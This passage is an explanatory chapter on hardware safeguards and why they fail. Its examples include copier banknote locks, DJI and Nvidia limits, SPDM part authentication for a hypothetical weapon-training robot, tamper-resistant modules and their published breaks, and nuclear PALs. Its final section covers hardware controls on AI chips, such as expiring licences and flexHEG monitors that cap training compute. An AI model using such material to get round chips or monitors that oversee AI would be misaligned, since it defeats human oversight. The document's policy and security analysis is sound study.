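Having few manufacturers and closed firmware makes it possible to introduce a lock, but does not make it last. These two conditions, along with a single fixed pattern, are the usual explanation for why the central banks' lock has lasted. They did help, since the banks had to persuade only a handful of companies and owners could not easily change the products. But Nvidia was a single manufacturer with closed firmware, and its first limit lapsed within three weeks. DJI's lock did not last either, although the company controlled both the aircraft and the app.

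The fixed pattern matters more because it makes the check accurate. The banknote lock rarely blocks a legitimate print or copy job, so manufacturers face almost no pressure to remove it. DJI's no-fly zones blocked rescue workers and licensed pilots, who complained, and the company eventually sided with them.

The reward for breaking the lock matters at least as much. Smith estimated that an unlimited RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit. Since the limit halved the mining rate, a miner with 1,000 cards stood to gain roughly $2,500 a day by removing it. Soldiers had an even stronger motive to unlock their drones. Once unlocked, the drones and graphics cards did everything their users wanted, whereas someone who gets a copier to accept a banknote still has to deceive a shopkeeper who can feel the ordinary paper and look for a watermark.

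Judged by these conditions, a printer lock looks more like DJI's than the copier's. Gun parts have no fixed mark, many companies make printers, hobbyists can build their own, and millions of machines without the lock are already in use. A lock may well stop some people who would give up at the first refusal, but it is unlikely to stop a dealer, who needs only one printer that will print the parts.

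| Lock | What it checks | Where the check runs | Who could alter it | How long it held | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI no-fly zones | The drone's position against a map | The drone and its app | DJI, and groups that modify firmware or apps | From 2013 to January 2025 in the US; modifiers defeated it on some models by 2023 | Warnings and Remote ID replaced most hard blocks |
| Nvidia mining limit | Whether the card is mining Ethereum | The driver, with signature checks by the card | Nvidia, and later makers of mining software | Under three weeks before a partial lapse; the revised version lasted about a year | Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022 |
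| Gun-blocking on 3D printers | Whether a design resembles a gun part | Undecided: the firmware, the slicer or an online service | Probably the manufacturer, and owners who can change the firmware | Not yet in use | New York's rule could start in 2029; California's waits for a standard |
| Banknote detection in copiers | A fixed pattern on the note | The copier's firmware | Mainly the manufacturer | Since the 1990s | Copiers still refuse many notes, while forgers increasingly use digital printers |

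## Checking that the parts are the approved ones

A central bank can put a machine-readable mark on its banknotes because it designs them, and a robot maker can similarly put a secret key in each part it approves. The maker then programs the robot to reject any part that cannot prove it has one. On the training robot, this check would replace the settings entry, which still listed a training light after someone mounted a real gun.

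The proof relies on digital signatures. A device uses a private key, which it never reveals, to sign a message. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature but cannot produce one.

### Secure boot

Before the robot checks its parts, it has to check its own program, or someone could delete the code that checks the parts. Secure boot checks the program each time the robot starts.

1. The processor first runs a short program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip, along with a copy of the maker's public key.
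2. This program reads the next one, the bootloader, and computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then verifies the maker's signature on that hash.
3. If the signature is valid, the bootloader runs and checks the control program in the same way. If a signature is missing or wrong, the robot does not start.

Deleting the rule against shooting people changes the control program's hash, and only the maker can sign the new hash. But the maker can sign a bad program by mistake, as Nvidia did with its graphics driver. Old versions also carry valid signatures, so designers have to block any that have known faults. The check happens only at startup, so it can miss changes made while the program is running.

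Secure boot alone would not have saved the recruit, because nobody had edited the robot's program.

### Challenging a part

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) describes the message sequence for checking a part. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computer equipment. SPDM became an international standard in February 2026, as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). DMTF designed SPDM for computer components, but the same messages could pass between a robot's controller and a mock gun with a chip inside.

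1. The controller sends GET_VERSION, GET_CAPABILITIES and NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS. The gun's replies settle which version of the protocol, which functions and which cryptographic methods they will use.
2. The controller sends GET_DIGESTS and GET_CERTIFICATE to obtain the gun's certificates. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to its owner. Each one in the chain carries the signature of the authority above it, up to a root authority that the controller already trusts.
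3. The controller sends CHALLENGE, which contains a random number of 32 bytes.
4. The gun signs a record of the exchange, including the random number, and returns the signature in a message called CHALLENGE_AUTH. The controller verifies it with the public key from the certificate.
5. The controller sends GET_MEASUREMENTS with a new random number and asks for a signed reply. The gun returns measurements, which are usually hashes of its firmware and settings.
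6. The controller verifies that signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects.

Steps 3 and 4 are component authentication, in which a part proves that it holds a private key. The gun signs its record of the messages, M₁, by computing s = Sign(private key, M₁). The controller accepts the gun only if Verify(public key, s, M₂) succeeds, where M₂ is the controller's own record. If anyone alters a message on the way, the two records differ and the check fails. Replaying an earlier reply also fails unless the controller picks the same random number again, which has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of happening.

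Steps 5 and 6, called attestation, detect when someone has changed the firmware of an approved gun. Such a gun still passes the challenge because it still holds its key.

Buying parts that support SPDM does not guarantee any of this protection, because DMTF requires only the opening negotiation and makes the challenge and the measurements optional. Some devices cannot take fresh measurements on request, so the controller has to restart them to get up-to-date values. Someone may also extract a key from an approved part by physically attacking it. DMTF strongly recommends giving each device a unique key, which lets a maker block one stolen key without disabling every other part.

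The part can check the controller in the same way. If the trigger motor accepted commands only from a controller that had passed a challenge, someone could not take over the motor just by connecting a different computer to it. The two devices can also agree on temporary keys to protect the commands that follow.

### The training robot with all three checks

Suppose the robot has secure boot, and its trigger motor gets power only after the device in the mount passes both the challenge and the measurement comparison.

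| What someone changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| Edits the robot's control program | Secure boot stops the robot from starting |
| Fits an electronic weapon that identifies itself as a training light | The weapon has no approved key and fails the challenge |
| Alters the firmware of an approved mock gun | The gun passes the challenge, but its measurements do not match |
| Fits an ordinary gun with no electronics | The robot gets no reply, and refuses to fire only if its designers treat silence as failure |
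| Puts a dangerous object in an approved gripper | Every check passes |

This is better than relying on a name that a developer types in. Even if a developer labelled the electronic weapon a training light, it could not sign the challenge.

The ordinary gun is a harder case because it has no electronics, and neither do many legitimate payloads, such as the inert devices that Spot can carry. A robot that refused every part that didn't respond to its check would also refuse these payloads, along with any genuine mock gun whose chip had broken.

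### Identity and physical effect

Authentication establishes which part is connected, but harm depends on what that part physically does. DMTF's standard measurement types include firmware, hardware configuration, firmware settings, version numbers and whether debugging is enabled, but none covers how hard a part hits or how sharp it is.

In the notation used earlier, f(c, h) is the worst harm that can follow from command c on hardware h. Split h into k, the parts that hold keys, and u, everything else that affects the harm, such as the object in a gripper. The guarantee then becomes

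f(c, k, u) ≤ H,

and authentication confirms only k. An approved gripper can hold a sponge or a kitchen knife, and its signature is the same either way. An approved motor can push a mock trigger, a real trigger, or a person standing too close. Even the approved part can change. If someone grinds a blunt tool down to a narrow edge, the chip in its handle still gives the right answer.

A valid reply shows only that an approved chip is connected. The chip and the barrel may not be part of the same object. Designers can make the two hard to separate through mechanical construction, but cryptography does not help with this.

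### What extra sensors can add

Sensors can narrow the range of possible u, so the guarantee has to hold only for objects that would produce the readings the robot gets. Three simple measurements show how much sensors can narrow that range.

A scale in the mount detects a gun that is much heavier or lighter than the approved mock gun. It works before any shot is fired and on objects without electronics, but it misses a real gun that weighs the same as the mock one.

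A controller can sometimes detect a swapped part from the motor's current, which in a typical electric motor rises in proportion to the turning force. Suppose the mock trigger needs a push of 5 newtons and the real one needs 25. The motor will draw roughly five times the current on the real trigger, and the controller may be able to stop it before the gun fires. This check fails if the two triggers need about the same force. In a gripper, the current roughly indicates how firmly the fingers are squeezing, but a table knife and a sharp knife can produce the same current.

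**Recoil.** A gun's recoil depends on the momentum of what it fires, p = mv. With the round figures used earlier, the pistol bullet has a momentum of 0.008 × 360 = 2.88 kg·m/s, 144 times the airsoft pellet's 0.0002 × 100 = 0.02 kg·m/s. A pulse of light produces practically no recoil, so even a crude sensor could distinguish the bullet from either. But the sensor detects recoil only once the gun fires, and the bullet reaches a person 10 metres away in about 0.03 seconds, so the sensor can prevent only later shots.

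The school could get around the delay by having the robot fire into a bullet trap before each exercise, with nobody in front of it. That would be the best of these tests because it measures the physical effect directly, rather than the gun's appearance or weight. It still covers only the gun and ammunition in the mount during the test, so someone has to guard the robot afterwards.

A gripper has no equivalent test. It is meant to pick up thousands of different objects, and any harm may depend on something no sensor in the hand can measure, such as what is in a cup.

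### Parts pairing and the right to repair

Parts pairing is a design in which a machine works fully only with components whose identity it has approved. This check can reject a real gun, but it can also reject a cheap replacement screen. Engadget's *Oregon’s new Right to Repair bill targets anti-repair practices* explains that parts pairing can stop a phone's owner from replacing a broken part with an equivalent one.

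Farm machinery repairers may also need the maker's software to diagnose a fault or set up a new electronic part. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the tractor maker Deere for giving the full version of its repair software only to its authorised dealers. The FTC alleged that this made farmers pay more and wait longer for repairs (Ferguson, 2026, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*).

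Supporters of a right to repair want owners and independent shops to have the parts, tools and manuals that authorised dealers get, which they argue would make repairs cheaper and reduce waste. Manufacturers reply that restrictions protect safety, intellectual property and warranties. *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a survey by the law firm Faegre Drinker, notes that the FTC took the intellectual property argument seriously in its 2021 report on repair but found many of the other arguments less persuasive.

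Safety is a better reason for pairing some parts than others. A badly made battery can catch fire, but an unapproved screen is unlikely to hurt anyone. Pairing may also deter theft, since a thief earns less from a stolen phone if its parts won't work in other phones. But a phone could in principle reject only parts that an owner had reported stolen, rather than every part the maker hadn't approved.

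### Oregon's law

The Oregon Legislature passed a ban on the most restrictive uses of parts pairing in March 2024. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1596* (2024) defines parts pairing broadly, as using software to identify components through a unique identifier. Identification itself remains legal. On consumer electronics first made and sold after 1 January 2025, a manufacturer may not use it to:

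- stop an owner or independent repairer from installing or using a working replacement part, even one the manufacturer has not approved;
- reduce the performance of the product; or
- show misleading warnings about unidentified parts that the owner cannot immediately dismiss.

The law allows pairing that limits a battery during a "thermal event", such as overheating. Manufacturers also do not have to supply tools that would override an owner's anti-theft settings without the owner's permission. The law does not cover many products, including cars, medical devices, farm machinery, power tools and game consoles.

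It would not apply to the training robot, because it covers only products that people generally use for personal, family or household purposes. A household robot with a replaceable gripper might well qualify, and its maker could then have trouble refusing an unapproved gripper that worked.

Oregon's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each day of a violation, but only for violations from July 2027 onwards.

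### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Other states differ on parts pairing. Colorado also prohibits it, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Right to Repair Landscape in 2026* (2026). Washington passed a ban in 2025 for products first made and sold after 1 January 2026, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Final Bill Report*. Texas's repair law, which took effect in September 2026, instead lets manufacturers require remote authorisation before a part works, according to Tech Care Association's *Right to Repair in 2026* (2026). An owner in Texas may therefore have a right to buy a part but still need the maker's permission to use it.

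These laws have had little enforcement so far. In late August 2026, Techdirt's *‘Right To Repair’ State Laws Continue To Surge, But Enforcement Remains Nonexistent* (2026) reported finding no state that had enforced its new repair law. Days later, Techdirt's Bode reported the first lawsuits under Colorado's law, which a private company, Acme Revival, had filed against three electronics makers for allegedly withholding parts, tools and manuals.

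In July 2026, Deere agreed in a settlement with the FTC to give farmers and independent repairers the same repair tools as its dealers by the end of the year, on terms lasting ten years. It must also share most future tools once more than half of its US dealer locations have them. The settlement still needed a court's final approval, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Deere Agrees to Settle FTC Lawsuit*. Deere's earlier voluntary agreements made similar promises but had few or no means of enforcement, according to 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement*.

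### Can a safety exception avoid a repair monopoly?

A law that permitted pairing "for safety" would let manufacturers, who profit from selling approved parts, decide which parts are dangerous. The Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation* warns that exemptions can accidentally create repair monopolies. The warning is reasonable, but some existing exceptions are narrow enough to avoid most of the problem.

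Oregon's battery exception depends on a dangerous event. It lets a phone limit a battery that is overheating, but not reject a battery just because another company made it.

Washington lets makers pair stand-alone biometric components, such as a fingerprint reader. An amendment by Barnard (2025), in *SHB 1483*, excludes those bundled with commonly replaced parts such as a screen, keyboard, port or battery. Otherwise a maker could build the fingerprint reader into the screen and pair both.

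Federal guidance on farm equipment offers a third model, in which a safeguard can be turned off during repairs. In February 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that clean-air law did not justify withholding repair tools. The law already lets people temporarily override emission controls to make a repair that restores proper working order, according to NCAT's *EPA Guidance Supports Farmers’ Right to Repair Their Own Equipment* (2026).

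A similar exception for robots could cover only the parts that determine how much harm a command does, such as a weapon mount or a cutting tool. Wheels, screens and cameras could still come from any supplier, unless a safety function depended on them. If a part failed the check, the robot would lose only the dangerous function, so a robot with an unapproved weapon mount could still walk but not fire.

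An organization other than the manufacturer can also approve parts. SPDM's certificates can lead to any root authority that the controller trusts, and one part can hold several certificate chains. An independent testing body could therefore approve any company's mock gun that met a published standard. Companies that sell parts would then no longer control approval, although the cost of testing might still keep small suppliers out.

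Letting the owner approve parts would be cheaper and would suit the military school, where the likely threat is an intruder or a careless member of staff. The school could keep the approving key in an office and test each new mock gun before signing its certificate. But an owner who wants to fit a real gun can approve it himself. A safeguard against owners therefore has to let somebody else veto their parts. A law can at most limit that veto to a few parts and give it to someone who doesn't sell them.

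Carmakers are fighting over a similar veto in Massachusetts, where voters approved a law in 2020 that opens vehicle data to owners and independent repairers. The carmakers argue that federal safety law overrides it. At a hearing in February 2026, the appeal judges suggested mediation to find a technical solution to the companies' cybersecurity concerns, according to the National Law Review's *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision*. The state's attorney general declined mediation, and the court had not ruled as of August.

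## How far hardware can resist tampering

An approved part can prove its identity only while its private key stays secret. Someone who has the part can try to read the key out of the chip or, if they have the whole robot, change the program that checks the parts. Makers therefore put keys and checks in hardware built to withstand physical attack. How well this works depends largely on who has unsupervised access to the device and for how long, and a robot's owner can have that access for years.

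### Four kinds of physical protection

Smith and Weingart (1998), in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*, distinguish four approaches.

- Tamper evidence leaves permanent marks on a device that someone has opened, like the broken seal on a medicine bottle.
- Tamper resistance, in the narrow sense, makes the device hard to get into. A thick steel case is an example.
- Tamper detection lets the device sense an attack, for instance through a switch under the lid.
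- Tamper response makes the device act when it senses an attack, usually by erasing its keys.

Tamper evidence only helps if someone looks for it. A seal on the training robot's controller would warn the school that somebody had opened the case if staff checked it before each exercise. Smith and Weingart feared that a carefully reassembled device could fool even trained analysts. The user may also be the attacker, and then nobody present has a reason to report signs of tampering.

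A strong case only delays an attacker who has plenty of time. Tamper response can erase the memory when someone breaks in, so the attacker may open the case and find no key. But erasing the key does not disable the motors, so it stops the training robot from firing only if the trigger motor rejects commands from a controller that has lost its key. Someone can still replace that motor with one that doesn't check for a key.

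### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the components that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. The standard defines four levels of security, which NIST describes as increasing and "qualitative". The summary below draws on Intertek's *FIPS 140-3 is the de-facto standard to certify cryptography* and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*.

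| Level | Physical protection | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No special protection | Approved cryptographic algorithms |
| 2 | Tamper evidence | Users must prove that they hold an authorised role |
| 3 | Tamper resistance | Users must prove their individual identity, and the module keeps its most sensitive data separate |
| 4 | The strongest physical protection, including against abnormal surroundings | The highest assurance overall |

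A software library on an ordinary computer can qualify for Level 1, so a buyer cannot judge a product's physical protection just from knowing that it meets FIPS 140-3. Even the higher levels don't specify how much time or money an attacker would need. The level also applies only to the module, so a robot could keep its keys in a Level 4 module and still have an exposed wire running from the module to the trigger motor.

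### The IBM 4758

Smith and Weingart describe the IBM 4758, a computer on a plug-in card that went on sale in August 1997. In one of their examples, the card is used for electronic cash. It holds a private key and a balance, and its owner could counterfeit money by changing the balance or copying the key. The card therefore has to keep secrets from its owner, as a robot would if its maker wanted to stop the owner from removing a rule.

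The protection works as follows.

1. Several layers of flexible sheet cover the circuit board like gift wrap. Each layer contains a grid of fine conductors, and a monitoring circuit detects any break, short circuit or change in conductivity.
2. A solid filling surrounds the wrapped board. The conductors are non-metallic and closely resemble the filling, so it is very hard to cut through one without disturbing the other.
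3. A battery keeps the monitoring circuit running when the card has no other power.
4. If the circuit detects an attack, it cuts the power to the memory that holds the secrets, which erases them, and it stops the processor.

Other sensors measure temperature, voltage and radiation, because extreme conditions could make the card malfunction or keep the memory from erasing properly.

The card can erase its secrets quickly because they fit in 8.5 kilobytes of battery-backed memory. A larger permanent memory holds programs and data, and *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that no such device is guaranteed enough power to erase it. The card therefore encrypts the sensitive data in the permanent memory and keeps the encryption key in the battery-backed memory. After an attack, the card might still run the same programs, but it could no longer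 prove that it was genuine.

The designers put the tamper response in hardware because a program would react too slowly. But a sealed package traps heat, which limits how fast the processor inside can run.

False alarms are a more awkward problem. A card erases its secrets if it gets too cold in storage or someone removes its battery clumsily, just as it would in an attack. A bank can replace the card, but a robot working outdoors might lose its keys on a winter night. Makers can reduce false alarms by making the sensors less sensitive, but this also helps attackers. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, describe a family of smartcard chips with a sensor for one kind of attack. The sensor raised so many false alarms in normal use that the card's operating system stopped using it.

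The 4758 earned the world's first Level 4 certificate under FIPS 140-1, an earlier edition of the standard, according to Smith, Perez and colleagues in *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor*. Even so, IBM (2000) claimed only that the card would keep its secrets despite "most foreseeable" attacks. In *is "secure" hardware worth it?*, Smith (2003) recalled that Weingart, who worked on the card's physical security, insisted that no device was "tamper-proof". Weingart thought a designer could only describe the defences, the attacks anticipated and the tests tried.

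### A chip with an excellent reputation

*Tamper Resistance*, by Ross Anderson and Markus Kuhn, uses a scale from IBM that sorts attackers into three classes: clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders, and funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists.

The Dallas DS5002FP was a security chip for payment terminals and pay-TV equipment. A European signals security agency had described the chip's product line as the most secure processors on general sale. Kuhn, who belonged to the lowest class of attacker on IBM's scale, broke the chip in a student laboratory with an ordinary computer and about $300 of other equipment. He developed the attack in less than three months. He extracted all the secrets from some pay-TV systems that used the chip and defeated a code lock that Germany's information security agency had set as a challenge.

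The attack used a flaw in how the processor handled encrypted instructions from its external memory, which the designers and evaluators had apparently not considered. It did not exploit a weakness in the encryption algorithm or penetrate the chip's casing, so a better casing would not have stopped it.

Anderson and Kuhn report that a senior official at a military agency read a draft of their paper and agreed that nobody can keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent. A designer can at most "impose cost and delay".

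They thought the critical question was whether an attacker could get unsupervised access to the device. Their example is a security module that banks used to check customers' PINs. It was basically a safe with a computer inside, and it erased its keys if someone opened the lid. A service engineer could have defeated it over two visits, but banks did not consider this a problem because they kept the modules under observation in a computer room and controlled service visits closely.

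The Dallas chip is now thirty years old, and two later cases suggest that certification still has not caught up, at least with attackers who have physical access to the device.

### Certified payment terminals

In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied the terminals where shoppers insert a card and type a PIN. They defeated two widely used models, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, both of which had passed an extensive certification process. ITPro's *Chip and PIN terminals hacked* quotes their estimate that an attack that should have cost $25,000 needed only a few household items and some ingenuity.

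Both terminals had switches to detect tampering, and the designers had sealed the place where each terminal stored its secrets. However, card details and PINs travelled unencrypted between the card and the terminal, and the researchers could tap that connection without setting off the protection. The training robot would have a similar gap if its sealed controller sent a plain "fire" signal down an exposed cable.

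The researchers reported the problem in November 2007 and later put questions to several organisations, including Visa, both manufacturers and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Ingenico did not reply, according to the University of Cambridge. In a follow-up article, *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson blamed the certification process as well as the design. The study covered only two models, so it does not show how common the fault was, but both had passed a process meant to find such faults.

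### The 2025 attacks on confidential computing

Confidential computing lets a customer run a program on somebody else's server without trusting the owner. The processor encrypts the program's data in memory and can sign an attestation that the right program is running. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. In October 2025, researchers published three attacks on these systems.

KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack on secure enclaves that its researchers developed with colleagues in Birmingham. *WireTap* (Seto, Duran and colleagues, 2025) broke the server version of SGX. A group at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix then presented TEE.fail (The Hacker News, 2025). The first two attacks worked only on servers with older DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail works on its successor, DDR5 (Schneier, 2025, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*).

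| Attack | What it broke | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Under 50 euros |
| WireTap | Intel SGX on DDR4 servers, including the keys that sign attestations | About $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR5 servers | Under $1,000 |

The manufacturers replied that physical attacks lay outside their threat model, the list of attacks that a product claims to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives this as the reason the company plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail. Intel noted that the WireTap and Battering RAM teams both assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware. Red Hot Cyber reports that Arm, another chip designer, also said its system did not cover physical access.

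Threat models for confidential computing have always excluded physical attacks, as Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes. But *Battering RAM* argues that manufacturers introduced memory encryption to prevent attacks like the one it describes. A customer who cannot visit the data centre has to trust its operator to guard the machines, and confidential computing was meant to reduce the need for that trust.

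The exclusion is still reasonable for a locked building with guards and cameras, but it would make little sense for a robot in its owner's garage, where physical access is the main threat. A robot maker that bought the same processors for their security features would get no protection against the owner, who is the person most likely to attack them.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, says that PALs guard against enemy countries, terrorists, American troops who have gone rogue or come under pressure, and America's own allies. PALs were originally introduced because of the allies. According to Anderson and Kuhn, President Kennedy ordered that about 7,000 American nuclear weapons in countries from Turkey to Germany be brought under firm control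 or removed.

Most details of permissive action links (PALs), the locks on nuclear weapons, are secret, but the guiding principle is public. Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who said that bypassing a PAL should be about as complex as "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end." The lock is built deep into the mechanism it guards, so a thief cannot simply remove it and keep a working weapon, and bypassing it should be about as hard as rebuilding the weapon.

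In a PAL, the lock and the function are so closely connected that an attack on one is likely to ruin the other. The drones and graphics cards, by contrast, worked just as well without their software locks.

PALs are used with other protections. Anderson and Kuhn write that the authorities consider PALs sufficient only when they are buried in the core of a large and complex weapon. Simpler weapons are kept in storage containers that sense interference. Both kinds of protection include mechanisms to deny a thief a usable weapon. Soldiers also guard the weapons, inspectors arrive without notice, and rival laboratories try to defeat the designs. Anderson and Kuhn wrote in 1996 that these measures had so far prevented rogue governments from stealing nuclear weapons, but outsiders cannot tell how much of that success is due to PALs.

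The principle also depends on the guarded function being hard to rebuild. If an attacker can replace a part for $100, a lock inside that part adds at most about $100 to the cost of an attack, however strong the lock is. Putting a lock in the training robot's trigger motor would therefore achieve very little, because the motor, unlike a nuclear warhead, is easy to replace.

The aiming program is probably the hardest part of the robot to replace. A designer could run it inside a module like the 4758, together with the rule about shooting people. Opening the module would erase the key that decrypts the aiming program, leaving the attacker with an arm that could not follow a target. This protection would lose its value once somebody published another adequate aiming program. It also would not stop the module from aiming a real gun that someone had fitted in place of the mock one.

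The protection a lock gives also depends on whoever sets the code. Bruce Blair, a writer on nuclear command, claimed that the launch code for American missiles was once 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused PALs with separate "use control systems". If Blair was right about those other systems, the people in charge of them had given up most of the protection without changing the hardware.

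### The attacker's sum

If hardware can only impose cost and delay, a designer needs to know how much cost is enough. Suppose that a criminal wants to unlock many machines of the same model for profit. Let F be the cost of the first successful attack, including research and ruined samples. Let c be the cost of repeating it on each device, and v the value he gains from each device. His profit from n devices is n(v − c) − F, so the attack pays if

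n(v − c) > F.

Suppose an attack costs F = $1,000,000 to develop and c = $50 per device to carry out, and each unlocked device sells for v = $500. The attacker makes $450 per device before the development cost, so he must sell more than 1,000,000/450 ≈ 2,222 devices to profit. If c is $2,000, he loses $1,500 on every device and cannot profit at any volume.

| First attack, F | Each further device, c | Value per device, v | The attack pays above |
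|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $50 | $500 | 2,222 devices |
| $10,000,000 | $50 | $500 | 22,222 devices |
| $1,000 | $50 | $500 | 2 devices |
| $1,000,000 | $450 | $500 | 20,000 devices |
| $1,000,000 | $2,000 | $500 | Never |

Making the first attack ten times as expensive only multiplies the threshold by ten, which may not matter for a product that sells a million units. F is also hard to estimate. Before TEE.fail, researchers had put the cost of equipment for such attacks at around $170,000, but TEE.fail carried one out with equipment that cost less than $1,000. With the same c and v, and counting only equipment, that difference would cut the threshold from 377 devices to two. Once somebody publishes an attack, F falls close to zero for everyone who copies it.

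Raising c above v is a safer aim, because the attack then loses money even if F is zero. Tamper response can raise c a great deal. Suppose each attempt costs $50 in labour, the device costs $1,000, and in two attempts out of three the device erases its keys and becomes useless. On average, each success then takes three attempts, which cost $150 in labour and ruin two devices worth $2,000 in total. The attacker's cost per unlocked device rises from $50 to $2,150. These figures are invented, and a practised attacker would probably ruin fewer devices over time, but the example shows how a tamper response that fails a third of the time can still make an attack unprofitable.

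The maker can also lower v by detecting and blocking stolen keys quickly, because a key that earns money for years is worth much more than one blocked within a week. Even without such measures, v varies a lot between products with similar chips. Ross Anderson observed that phone customers have no real motive to break into their own SIM cards, whereas pay-TV cards face a more serious threat.

### Preventing class breaks

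A class break is an attack that, once found, works cheaply on every device of the same kind, so c in the attacker's sum is very small. The modified drone firmware was a class break. If it had cost $1 million to develop, that would have been $4 for each of the 250,000 drones that the Russian volunteers claimed to have modified.

Devices that share a secret key are especially vulnerable, because anyone who extracts the key from one can use it against all the others. The 4758 avoids this because each card generates its own key from a physical source of randomness and never releases the private half. Hackers who broke into a few cards would learn none of the secrets in the rest, which was one of the project's main goals, according to Dyer and colleagues.

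Unique keys do not prevent every class break. Each Dallas chip also had its own key, but Kuhn's method exploited a flaw that all the chips shared. He would still have had to connect his equipment to every chip he wanted to break. This need for physical access to each machine is hardware's greatest advantage over a lock that exists only in software, since an attacker can copy modified software to thousands of machines in an afternoon.

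Anderson and Kuhn advise engineers to assume that some devices will fail and to design the system so that breaking "a moderate number" of them is not disastrous. For electronic wallets, they suggest ways to detect intrusions and recover from them. A company with 10,000 robots could follow this advice by giving every robot its own keys, watching for a key that appears in two places, and being able to block one robot without disabling the others.

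This helps the military school much less. Someone who wants to kill a recruit needs only one robot, so n is 1, and he will go ahead if the killing is worth more to him than F + c. That value doesn't depend on a robot's resale price, and no maker can be confident of setting F above it. The banks protected their PIN-checking modules more cheaply by keeping them in a guarded room. The school could do the same with the robot, and the guard could also notice someone walking in with a real gun.

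## Hardware limits on AI chips

An AI model is harder to guard than a robot because nobody can watch every copy of it. A model's abilities are stored in a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can easily copy it, and can often retrain the copy until it stops following a rule against harm. Some researchers therefore want to add hardware-enabled mechanisms to the advanced chips that train and run the largest models. These are functions built into or around a chip that report or limit its use.

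*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through its hardware. Chips suit this purpose because they are physical objects from very few suppliers. As of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories worldwide made chips at the most advanced sizes, and TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States dominated the business. A large training run also uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide.

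### Licences that expire

Ansari summarises early proposals that two American research organisations published in 2024. One of them, RAND, described "offline licensing", in which a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. A training run that normally takes a month would then take more than eight years. RAND also described a "fixed set", in which a chip can exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips approved in advance. This would make it harder to combine chips from many small purchases into one large cluster.

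The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop hardware limits for AI chips, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

The researcher James Petrie has designed a circuit to enforce an expiring licence. Thousands of small blocks across the chip each control a piece of essential logic and count down an allowance that only a new licence can refill. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. The design resembles the coded locks on nuclear weapons in that the lock is built throughout the device it protects. However, the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no single boundary protecting them.

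An expiring licence can switch a chip off, but it can't distinguish one kind of work from another.

### Inside a flexHEG

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could make that distinction. Its two physical parts are a guarantee processor and a tamper-proof enclosure.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything else. It can read all instructions and data that enter or leave the chip and some of the chip's internal state, and it can encrypt and sign the chip's output. It is a reference monitor in Anderson's sense because nothing reaches the chip without passing through it.

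The enclosure holds the AI chip, the guarantee processor and all of the chip's memory. Keeping the memory inside is an improvement because the 2025 memory-bus attacks tapped the connection between a processor and memory outside it. Like IBM's sealed card, the enclosure has a detection circuit that erases the keys inside if someone tries to open it. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses that permanently ruin the AI chip. It is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

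The guarantee processor's firmware can include optional rules that let the device block forbidden work. Even without these rules, the device can sign claims about its own work, such as that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train, while keeping the details private. The power to set and change the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of governments. To keep every device current, the guarantee processor could block its chip unless the owner installs an update about every three months.

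This flexibility has a cost, because every update puts a new program in the monitor that someone has to test completely again.

### One rule from update to enforcement

Suppose five governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations unless the model has passed a safety test. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that number of operations poses a systemic risk. The voting rule and chip speeds below are invented, but each step uses functions that Petrie and colleagues describe.

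1. Programmers write the rule as firmware and publish the code, and each government's experts examine it.
2. The governments sign the update. The guarantee processors accept it only if it carries at least three valid signatures.
3. Owners install it within three months, or their chips stop working.
4. A company starts training a model on 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Every guarantee processor counts its own chip's operations and sends signed totals to the others.
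5. Together the chips do 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they reach 10²⁵ after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The guarantee processors then refuse to continue the run.
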